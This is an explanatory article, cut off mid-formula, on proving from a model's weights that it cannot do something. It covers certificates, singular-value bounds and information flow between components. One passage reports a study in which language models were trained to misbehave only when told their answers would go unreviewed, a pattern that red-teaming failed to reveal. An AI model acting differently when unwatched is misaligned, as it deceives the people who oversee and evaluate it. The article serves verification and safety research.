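# Proving from the weights alone that a neural network cannot perform a behavior

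## What would it take to prove from its weights that a model cannot do something?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network's output depends only on the input, the weights and a fixed procedure for combining them (plus some random numbers, if the software samples its outputs). A claim like "this model never prints the word *detonate*" is therefore a claim about a known list of numbers. Someone could try to prove it the way one proves that a polynomial has no root between 0 and 1, by reasoning about all the inputs at once instead of testing them one by one.

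People usually learn what a model does by running it on many inputs, but this only shows how it behaves on those inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. Red-teaming shows that the attacks people tried have failed, but not whether others would work. A proof from the weights would cover the untried inputs too, but it first requires a definition of "cannot do something", which is itself difficult.

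### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with nearly the smallest possible network, $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$, whose weights are the constants 2 and 1. On the input 3, the inner sum $2x+1$ is 7. On the input −4, it is −7, which the max turns into 0. These intermediate values are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. For every $x$ between −3 and −1, the inner sum is at most −1, so the output is 0. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

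Large language models are almost all transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote at the AI company Anthropic in a form that suits the analysis of weights. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every layer adds something. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

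$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ that of its MLP layer. No layer overwrites the total; to remove something, a later component has to add its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Components interact with the stream only through matrices. Each component gets its input by multiplying the stream vector by a read matrix, then multiplies its result by a write matrix and adds the product to the stream. Researchers call these operations "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

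Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. A head's QK map (for "query" and "key") fixes where to attend: it computes a score for each pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into fractions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The OV map ("output" and "value") fixes what to copy. What the head adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

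where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and the product $W_O W_V$ is the OV map. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and some way on reaches the word "Aunt" again. In a suitable head the QK map puts most of the weight on the earlier "Sally", and the OV map copies it forward, so that "Sally" becomes a likely next word. A single head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore easily write into parts of the stream that do not overlap.

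MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a non-linear function such as $\max(0, \cdot)$ to every entry of the result, and multiply by a second matrix. The vector between the two matrices typically has four times as many entries, called "neurons", as the stream has dimensions. The non-linear step makes proofs harder because the second matrix's input depends on which entries were positive. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress on them.

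Most transformers also normalize: before a component reads the stream, they rescale the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the neighboring weights, which works up to a scale factor that varies with the input. For a claim that some product of matrices is exactly zero the factor does no harm, as zero times anything is zero. A claim that some effect is merely *small* needs a bound on the factor. (The factor also depends on the whole stream vector, so every component has some influence, through it, on what later components receive.)

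At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the last stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks the next token, for instance by always choosing the most likely one. A pathway is a route through the network along which one part can influence another. The shortest pathway skips every layer and runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding. It can carry only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

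### The form of a certificate

A certificate is a checkable proof that, for these weights, the forbidden event $F$ does not occur on any input in the domain $D$.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) turns such sentences into questions about a maximum. It uses a quantity $\psi$ that is positive exactly when $F$ occurs. If $F$ is "the model picks token $t$", then $\psi$ can be the logit of $t$ minus the highest other logit. Let $V$ be the largest value of $\psi$ on $D$. Ignoring ties, $F$ never occurs on $D$ if $V$ is zero or less. Computing $V$ exactly is often infeasible, but a proven upper bound $C$ can be enough. A bound of −0.3 proves that the model never picks $t$ on $D$, but a bound of 2 is inconclusive, because $V$ could be positive, or it could be −5 and the bound loose.

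*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bounds a model's score from its weights in two parts. The first is a computation that takes the weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in that architecture, this number never exceeds the model's true score. The paper's model has one attention head and no MLP layer, and it must output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the model on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs is also a proof, because it covers the whole domain. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and 100-token prompts has about $10^{470}$ possible inputs, which is too many to run.

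Their theorems bound average accuracy, which is weaker than proving that a model never does something. One of their less compute-intensive proofs guarantees about 95% accuracy, so the model could still give nearly 800,000 wrong answers.

Methods for proving that a model cannot do something differ in whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A sound method never certifies something false, and a complete method can certify every true case. Suppose a guard wants to know whether a locked suitcase contains an umbrella, and that umbrellas are rigid and 90 centimeters long. The guard measures the outside of the case along its longest diagonal and gets 70 centimeters. The inside must be shorter, so the case contains no umbrella. This test is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot show that a big trunk has no umbrella in it, even when that is true. Such a test yields a one-sided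 certificate, meaning that success proves absence but failure proves nothing. Unpacking the case would be sound and complete, but slow. Shaking it and listening would be unsound, because an umbrella might not make a noise.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the matching definitions for networks. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs and answers true, false or unknown. It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. Completeness alone is not very useful under these definitions. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for attacks is complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, because a safe model has no attacks to find.

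The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that an incomplete solver may return "violated" even when the property holds, because only its approximation of the network violates the property. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that complete verifiers, given enough time, either find a proof or produce a genuine counterexample, an input on which $F$ occurs, but they take more computing time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method with the opposite limitation to that of incomplete solvers. It bounds the probability of harmful output only from below, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

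### Pathway, behavior, capability

The claim that a model cannot do something may be about a pathway, meaning that one component cannot pass anything to another along a particular route. It may be about behavior, meaning what the model outputs on inputs from a stated domain. Or it may be about capability, meaning what anyone could get the model to do with some prompt, tool or further training. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and a proof about a pathway or behavior may not rule out the capability.

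A toy network shows the difference between proving that a pathway is absent and proving that a behavior is absent. Its residual stream has two entries, $u$ and $v$. An attention head writes only into $u$. A neuron reads only $v$ and sets the logit of a forbidden token $t$ to $10\max(0, v-1)$. The logit of a harmless token $s$ is always 5, and the model picks whichever token has the higher logit. The head's write vector is $(1,0)$ and the neuron's read vector is $(0,1)$. Their product is 0, so there is provably no pathway from the head to the neuron. For all inputs with $v$ between 0 and 1, the logit of $t$ is 0, which proves that the model never picks $t$ on that domain. But at $v = 2$ the logit of $t$ is 10 and the model picks $t$, even though the head is still disconnected from the neuron.

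Even a certificate that covers every possible input does not rule out the model gaining the capability through a small change to its weights. Suppose the embedding can only produce $v = 0$ or $v = 1$, so no prompt yields $t$. If fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) changes just one number, moving the neuron's threshold from 1 to 0, the logit of $t$ at $v = 1$ rises to 10.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built something similar in real language models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with public weights, to misbehave only when the operator's instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy, for example, left out obvious dangers under those instructions. Each copy was paired with a control model that lacked the hidden behavior. The researchers tried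 ten kinds of attack on every model, collecting 100 answers for each, and the bad behavior appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. They then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the behavior in question, allowing only 5% of the trainable parameters to change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior ended up showing it more strongly than its control.

Kane and colleagues got a similar result in a model where nobody had planted anything. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger public model, changing 5% of the trainable parameters recovered 64% of the effect of full fine-tuning for falsely claiming to have run code, but none of it for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. This is useful evidence of how close a model is to a behavior, but it is not a proof. When they let too many parameters change, the control models learned the behavior too, and the gap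 between the models closed.

With unlimited training, almost any large model can probably learn almost any behavior, so a certificate that a capability is absent would be close to false by definition unless it specified limits, such as a maximum prompt length, a list of permitted tools and a cap on training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (direct interference with the activations) brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Fine-tuning blurs this distinction because it may bring out an existing capability or teach a new one, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to distinguish the two. A model may also have a capability that does not appear in its ordinary outputs. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports no instance of a particular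 kind of content in 300 ordinary answers from three models, although all three could produce it under targeted questioning.

### Data-free does not mean assumption-free

An analysis is data-free if it uses only the weights and the architecture and never runs the model on sample inputs. The analyst doesn't have to worry about unrepresentative samples, but must still choose $D$ and $F$, which the weights don't specify.

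Even a forbidden event as clearly defined as "outputs token $t$" is not fully specified. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the software samples from the full distribution, "never outputs $t$" is false of every transformer, at least in exact arithmetic. The specification has to either name a decoding rule that always takes the top token or set a limit on the probability of $t$. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, specify these details for secret leakage. They fix a set of prompts, a decoding rule and a judge (a program that decides whether an output reveals the secret), and then ask whether the leak probability stays within a stated limit for every prompt in the set.

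"Writes a dangerous plan" has no formal definition. Albarghouthi notes the same about recognizing cats, and says people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically. Verifiers instead prove narrower properties, such as that an aircraft collision-avoidance network advises a right turn if an intruder approaches from the left. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation picks a decidable stand-in, and the guarantee holds relative to it. The stand-in may be a string match, a code analyzer or another neural network; in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) it is a classifier. Feng and Stiller count paraphrases, translations and encodings of a secret as leaks, but only those that the judge's decoder can recognize, so a correct proof could still miss a leak.

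Kezins and colleagues try to derive a specification from examples instead. They study guardrail classifiers, separate models that screen text for harmful content. They take 10,000 toxic texts, record the vector that each one produces just before the classifier's final decision, draw boxes around those vectors and compute exactly whether the classifier flags every point inside. None of the three classifiers they tested does. The computation is sound, but it is much less clear what the boxes represent. For the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box around 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23% of the toxic examples held back for checking. The method also cannot turn an unflagged point back into a text, and because its specification is made from samples, it loses the advantage of needing no data.

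Using language models to write the specifications has not helped much so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatically translating ordinary language into formal logic produces formulas that are mostly well formed but often mean the wrong thing. A correct proof of the wrong formula is arguably worse than no proof, because people will rely on it.

### What proves, what estimates and what describes

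Examining a model's weights can show how it works without proving anything about it. In the model that picks the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues found that one direction in the QK map outweighs the next by a factor of about 620, and that deleting the part of the map that depends on token order left accuracy almost unchanged. These findings probably describe the model correctly. To prove a bound, however, they had to show that it holds even when every part their description did not explain is assumed to take its worst possible value, a method they call "pessimal ablation". Much work on weights stops at the description, but some of it reaches a proof over a narrow domain. For instance, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about which token an attention head attends to, for all small perturbations of a single input.

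| Kind of analysis | What it does | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Null space and singular values of a weight matrix | Proves | What one linear map cannot pass on or amplify |
| Alignment score between two components | Proves if exactly zero, otherwise describes | One direct connection |
| Limits from size and depth | Proves | Every network of that architecture, under stated assumptions |
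| Incomplete verification | Proves or leaves open | One output property on a stated domain |
| Complete verification | Proves or refutes, given enough time | The same, in practice for small networks |
| Proof built on the mechanism (Gross and colleagues) | Proves | Average accuracy of a very small model |
| Attention certificate (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*) | Proves | The neighborhood of one input |
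| Limited-parameter fine-tuning (Kane and colleagues) | Estimates | How close a behavior lies |
| Scanner that looks for suspicious weights | Estimates | Resemblance to known bad models |
| Account of a circuit or attention pattern | Describes | How the model seems to work |

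## What does a single weight matrix rule out?

Every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices, so the simplest proofs from weights concern one matrix at a time. A matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. Its singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

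The $v_i$ are input directions, the $u_i$ are output directions, and the numbers $\sigma_i$, called singular values, are gains. All the direction vectors have length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The product $Wx$ is the sum of the $u_i$, each multiplied by $\sigma_i$ and by the component of $x$ along $v_i$. The largest gain, $\sigma_1$, is the operator norm of $W$, so no input's length grows by more than that factor.

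The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ has one channel with a gain of 2, whose input and output directions are both $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and its other gain is 0. The output depends only on the sum of the input's two entries, so $(3,1)$ and $(0,4)$ both give $(4,4)$. The difference between the entries provably has no effect. Looking for zeros among the weights would not reveal this, because none of the four weights is zero.

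### What a head cannot read or write

The inputs that a matrix maps to zero form its null space. If $n$ is in the null space of a read matrix $W$, then $W(x+n) = Wx$ for every $x$, so the component cannot read $n$ through that matrix on any prompt. The possible outputs of a write matrix form its column space. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the columns, then $u \cdot Wz = 0$ for every $z$, and the component cannot write anything along $u$.

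GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for testing, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and attention heads of 64 dimensions. A head's value matrix therefore has 64 rows and 768 columns, so at most 64 of its gains can be above zero, and it maps at least 704 dimensions to zero. Training determines which dimensions these are, but this minimum follows from the matrix's shape alone. The head's output is likewise confined to at most 64 dimensions, plus one fixed vector if the model has bias terms (constants added to the result). In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) folded the biases into these maps in GPT-2 Small and found a rank, or number of non-zero gains, of 65.

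The head as a whole may still respond to vectors in these 704 dimensions, because its QK map is built from two more read matrices, the query and key matrices. All three matrices map a shared subspace of at least $768 - 3 \times 64 = 576$ dimensions to zero. Even a vector in that subspace has some influence on the head through normalization.

The exclusion also tends to disappear across a whole layer. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads per layer, and $12 \times 64 = 768$, so the heads can together read the entire stream unless their value matrices overlap. An MLP layer's read matrix has 3,072 rows, more than the 768 needed to leave no null space.

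Some newer models are more restricted because their heads share value matrices. Llama 2 70B has a stream of 8,192 dimensions and 64 heads per layer, which share only 8 value matrices (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*). Each value matrix has 128 rows, so together the 8 matrices in a layer can read at most 1,024 dimensions. This leaves a subspace of at least 7,168 dimensions that provably none of them can read. The queries have no such limit, since each head has its own query matrix.

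Gains that the shape does not force to zero are rarely exactly zero after training, though they can come close. GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so its shape does not force it to have a null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) nevertheless reports that the matrix's gains drop to nearly zero from about the 755th onwards, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively into those last dozen or so directions. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the logits, but they affect them indirectly by lengthening the stream vector, which the final normalization then rescales.

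### A bound that holds for every prompt

When a gain is small but not zero, one can at best prove that some effect never exceeds a stated size. This requires a limit on the size of the input, which normalization provides. RMS normalization divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor. Cancedda folds the scale factors into the next matrices, leaving a vector whose norm (length) is at most $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream.

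Write $W_{OV}$ for the head's OV map with the scale factors folded in, $\hat x_j$ for the normalized vector at position $j$, and $u$ for a direction of length 1. The amount that the head writes along $u$ at position $i$ is

$$u \cdot \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\hat x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}^{\top}u)\cdot \hat x_j \;\le\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|W_{OV}^{\top}u\|\,\|\hat x_j\| \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\|W_{OV}^{\top}u\|.$$

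The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. For the second, each $\hat x_j$ has length at most $\sqrt d$, and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the sum is an average, which cannot exceed its largest term. The same limit applies to writes in the opposite direction, $-u$. (If the model has bias terms, they add a fixed amount that one can read off the weights.)

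Suppose $d = 768$ and $\|W_{OV}^{\top}u\| = 0.05$. Then the head never writes more than $27.7 \times 0.05 \approx 1.39$ along $u$. This bound holds for prompts of any length and in any language, and for any attention pattern. It doesn't depend on the embedding matrix, so it also covers stream vectors that no text could produce, such as those an attacker creates by editing activations.

That generality makes the bound loose. The head reaches 1.39 only if it puts all its attention on positions where the normalized stream points exactly along $W_{OV}^{\top}u$, which may not happen on any prompt. For a stream vector in a random direction, the write would typically be about 0.05, 28 times smaller.

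Measurements in GPT-2 Small show a similar gap. Ahmad and colleagues list a direction in layer 11, head 7 with a gain of 22.07. By the argument above, a normalized input could have a component of almost 28 along the corresponding input direction. On prompts that call for "he" or "she", that component averaged about 0.76. This average comes from one narrow family of prompts, so it can't replace the bound, but it suggests how much a worst-case calculation may overstate ordinary behavior.

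### An exact maximum for bilinear layers

MLP layers are harder to analyze this way because of their non-linear step. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) studies a simpler variant, the bilinear layer, which multiplies its input by two different matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies an output matrix. It has no other non-linear step, so its output along any chosen direction is a quadratic form $x^{\top}Qx$, where the weights determine the symmetric matrix $Q$.

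A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and in terms of these

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

If $x$ has length 1, the squares $(v_i \cdot x)^2$ add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. This average cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it reaches that value when $x$ is the corresponding eigenvector, so the largest eigenvalue is the exact maximum, not just an upper bound. For longer inputs, the maximum is the largest eigenvalue times the squared length of $x$. If no eigenvalue is positive, no input can make the layer produce a positive output in that direction.

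For a layer that computes $x_1x_2$, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, so the maximum output over inputs of length 1 is ½, which $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ attains. Bounding the two factors separately gives 1, because each can reach 1 on its own. The eigenvalue bound is tighter because the factors cannot both reach 1 on the same input.

Pearce and colleagues mostly use eigenvalues for interpretation. In a small language model trained on simple stories, they examined an output feature that activates when a negation such as "not" is combined with negative sentiment. Its largest eigenvalue was 0.62 and its most negative was −0.66, both far from the rest. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. In a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping only a few of the 512 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

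A correlation or an average accuracy can be high even if the discarded eigenvectors dominate on rare inputs, so neither result proves anything about those eigenvectors. But on an input of length 1, the discarded terms together add at most the largest discarded eigenvalue (or zero, if none is positive), so one can keep the simple description and add a proven margin of error. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounding the leftover weights this way could plausibly lead to safety guarantees.

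The exact result has a narrow scope. Leading language models mostly use a related layer called SwiGLU, which applies a non-linear function to one of the two factors, so its output is not a quadratic form. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform about as well for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. That makes them a realistic alternative, but developers have to choose them before training. Stacking two bilinear layers gives a polynomial of degree four, and a single eigendecomposition does not give its maximum. The analyst also needs a meaningful output direction. In shallow models, the unembedding supplies one. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable parts and need data to train.

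### Labels for singular vectors

Researchers have also tried to work out what individual channels do. For an attention head, this means assigning a concept, such as "red" or "names of people", to an input or output direction.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did this for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. They decomposed the OV map of every head in the last four layers of its image encoder, which gave 4,096 output directions. An algorithm then described each direction as a combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. For the top direction of one head, it chose "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. The decomposition uses only weights, but the labeling also uses some data, because it subtracts an average image embedding computed from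 a large photo collection.

The labels capture something about how the model works. Gentile and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against the wrong habitat. They asked a language model which labels related to backgrounds or locations, then set the gains of those directions to zero. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen directions lowered it to 45.1%.

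Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied whether channels found by linear algebra correspond to concepts, using a toy model in which they could observe the true features (the directions that represent concepts). The model packed 20 features into 10 dimensions. They trained an attention head to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the attending position and another at the attended position. After training, the head's QK map had a single large gain, and the two directions for that gain lined up with the two features. They also proved that, under the assumptions of their model, this alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly over the space. Features in real models are not spread evenly, but when the researchers made the toy features nearly as uneven as their estimate for the most uneven layer of GPT-2,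 the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 (1 means identical directions).

Nobody knows the true features in real language models, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of channels matching features, which is that a few channels should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four channels were typically enough. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the directions but kept the gains, so a few large gains cannot explain it. This is decent but indirect evidence for alignment, and it comes from selected heads on one task.

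To find how many channels a task needs, Ahmad and colleagues gave every channel in GPT-2 Small an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while turning off as many channels as possible. On the "Mary and John" task, about 9% of the channels reproduced the original prediction 77% of the time. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% reproduced it 86% of the time. On a task where the answer must be a year later than a given one, about 5% reproduced it only 33% of the time.

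They also found that the sixth head in layer 9, which earlier studies had described simply as copying names, has several functions. Its top channel picks out the first token of the text. Its 7th channel separates names (average score +3.5) from action words like "went" and "gave" (−4.4). Its 28th channel also highlights names, in some examples more strongly at their first mention. Someone who labeled only the top five channels would have missed both name channels.

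### Why small gains can carry large effects

A gain measures how strongly a channel responds to an input of length 1 pointing exactly along its input direction. The channel's actual contribution also depends on the input's component in that direction. A QK map takes two inputs, one from each position, so a channel contributes its gain times both components. A channel with a gain of 0.1 and components of 20 and 20 contributes 40, more than the 10 contributed by a channel with a gain of 10 and components of 1 and 1.

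The worst case follows from the same norm limit as before. With $d = 768$ and heads of 64 dimensions, a channel with a gain of 0.1 can add up to $0.1 \times 768 / \sqrt{64} = 9.6$ to an attention score (scores are divided by the square root of the head's dimension). Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this can multiply one token's share of attention, relative to another's, by $e^{9.6}$, or about 15,000. Ruling out an effect of the small channels requires bounding them like this, and labels on the large channels don't help.

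Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention in Pythia often came from channels with some of the smallest gains. Conversely, the GPT-2 direction with a gain of 22.07 had almost the same average activation on prompts about men (0.755) as on prompts about women (0.774), and Ahmad and colleagues' method turned it off. Its label as a female gender direction correctly describes the words it promotes, such as "herself" and "her", but the direction barely distinguished men from women on these prompts.

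Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, sorted the channels of each matrix in a Pythia model by gain, divided them into tenths, and removed one tenth at a time from all matrices of the same type. In the MLP matrices, removing the tenth with the smallest gains hurt predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. They then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. They warn that deleting small channels from a model with safety training could erase that training, which would fit their result, but they did not test this.

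The effect is starker in the unembedding. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that deleting the 20% of the unembedding's directions with the smallest gains increased the prediction loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting a random 20%. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. An increase of 1.24 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 3.5 on a typical prediction.) When a smaller share of directions was deleted in Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the low-gain ones even changed the logits more than deleting random ones. This can happen only if the residual stream has much larger components along those directions than along others.

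Labels are an especially poor basis for claiming that a model has lost an unwanted function. Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP stop retrieving violent or sexual content by deleting or reversing the directions with unsafe labels. They searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries and counted how often the matching safe item appeared in the top ten. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained for safety reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The edit did not change the MLP layers, and it is unclear how much of the remaining behavior came from them rather than from directions with harmless labels.

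A direction may also have almost no effect through one matrix but be essential to others. Cancedda studied the 5% of directions to which Llama 2's unembedding responds least. In the 13-billion-parameter version, an early MLP layer writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely within these directions. An attention head has to attend somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy, and many heads attend to this first token, which is known as an attention sink. When Cancedda filtered the output of that MLP layer, predictions stayed poor until the filter let the bottom 5% through. With that 5% intact, deleting a quarter of the other directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

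## When do the weights show that one component cannot pass information to another?

An attention head can write only into the column space of its write matrix, and a later component can respond only to what its read matrix does not map to zero. Whether the head can pass anything directly to the later component therefore depends on how the two matrices fit together. Call the write matrix $W$ and the read matrix $R$. If the writer's internal result is $z$, it adds $Wz$ to the residual stream, and the reader receives

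$$R(x + Wz) = Rx + RWz,$$

where $x$ is everything else in the stream. If the product $RW$ is zero, the second term vanishes for every $z$, so nothing can pass along the direct connection on any prompt, whatever non-linear step the reader applies afterwards. If $RW$ has even one non-zero entry, some $z$ changes what the reader receives. The direct linear channel is therefore absent exactly when $RW = 0$.

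$RW = 0$ means that every direction the writer can write is perpendicular to every direction the reader can read. The two components may still use the same entries of the stream. For example, the writer may change only the difference between two entries while the reader uses only their sum.

If $RW = 0$, one component cannot pass information directly to the other, apart from the small influence that every write has through normalization. A third component could still read the write and pass it on. A non-zero product shows only that some $z$ would get through, and the network may never produce that $z$.

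GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so if a component adds the same amount to every entry, no component can read that change. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) builds this subtraction into every read matrix before multiplying, which leaves out only LayerNorm's input-dependent scale factor.

Training is unlikely to produce exact zeros. For the value matrix of one GPT-2 Small head to read nothing that another head writes, all $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ dot products between their read and write directions would have to be zero, and nothing in training pushes them all the way there. A developer could force them to zero after training by removing from $W$ its projection onto the directions that $R$ reads. The edited model then has a certificate for that connection, but it may have lost useful information that the connection carried.

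### How much can get through

When $RW$ is not zero, the largest gain of the connection is its operator norm $\|RW\|$, which some direction of $z$ attains.

The gain depends on how strongly one component writes, how strongly the other reads, and how well their directions line up. Principal angles measure this alignment. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines the first principal angle, $\theta_1$, as the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. In practice, one computes the angles from two matrices, $U$ and $U'$, whose columns form orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

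Let $P_R$ be the projection onto the directions that $R$ reads and $P_W$ the projection onto those that $W$ writes. Then $R = RP_R$ and $W = P_WW$, so

$$\|RW\| = \|R\,P_RP_W\,W\| \le \|R\|\,\|P_RP_W\|\,\|W\| = \|R\|\,\|W\|\cos\theta_1.$$

If the two matrices have operator norms of 3 and 2 and the cosine between their best-aligned directions is 0.1, the gain is at most 0.6. It may be much smaller, because the writer may barely write along those directions or the reader may barely read from them. For a known pair of matrices, computing $\|RW\|$ directly is better, and the angle is mainly useful for explaining the result. Angles can also help prove that a channel is open. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) uses them to bound the singular values of a product from below, but that bound becomes trivial once one of the directions involved is perpendicular to the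 other subspace.

The angle bound is often loose even for components that have nothing to do with each other. In GPT-2 Small, a head reads or writes 64 of 768 dimensions, and one might expect two unrelated heads to be nearly perpendicular. Random matrix theory gives the answer for random subspaces. Collins, in *Product of random projections, Jacobi ensembles and universality problems*, showed that their squared cosines follow a distribution already known from statistics. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, uses the same distribution for correlations between groups of financial variables and gives its upper edge. If the subspaces take up fractions $c_1$ and $c_2$ of the whole space, the largest squared cosine is close to

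$$\left(\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)} + \sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}\right)^2$$

when the dimensions are large. With $c_1 = c_2 = 64/768$ this is 0.306, so the best-aligned cosine is about 0.55. The angle therefore improves on the plain product of the two norms by less than a factor of two.

Wider streams help somewhat. The same formula gives a cosine of about 0.25 for 128-dimensional heads in Llama 2 70B's 8,192-dimensional stream. But a whole MLP layer with no null space can read every direction, so the cosine is 1 and the angle doesn't help.

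### Three ways into an attention head

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. For V-composition, the relevant product is the later head's OV map times the earlier head's OV map. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes the result as a "virtual attention head", because the two heads together move information in a way that neither does alone.

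Queries and keys are more complicated because an attention score depends on the stream at two positions, and the earlier head may have written at both. Let $\Delta_i$ be what it wrote at position $i$ and $\bar x_i$ the rest of the stream there. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, where $d_\text{head}$ is the dimension of a head, Wang splits the later head's score into four terms:

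$$\bar x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\bar x_j \;+\; \bar x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\Delta_j \;+\; \Delta_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\bar x_j \;+\; \Delta_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\Delta_j.$$

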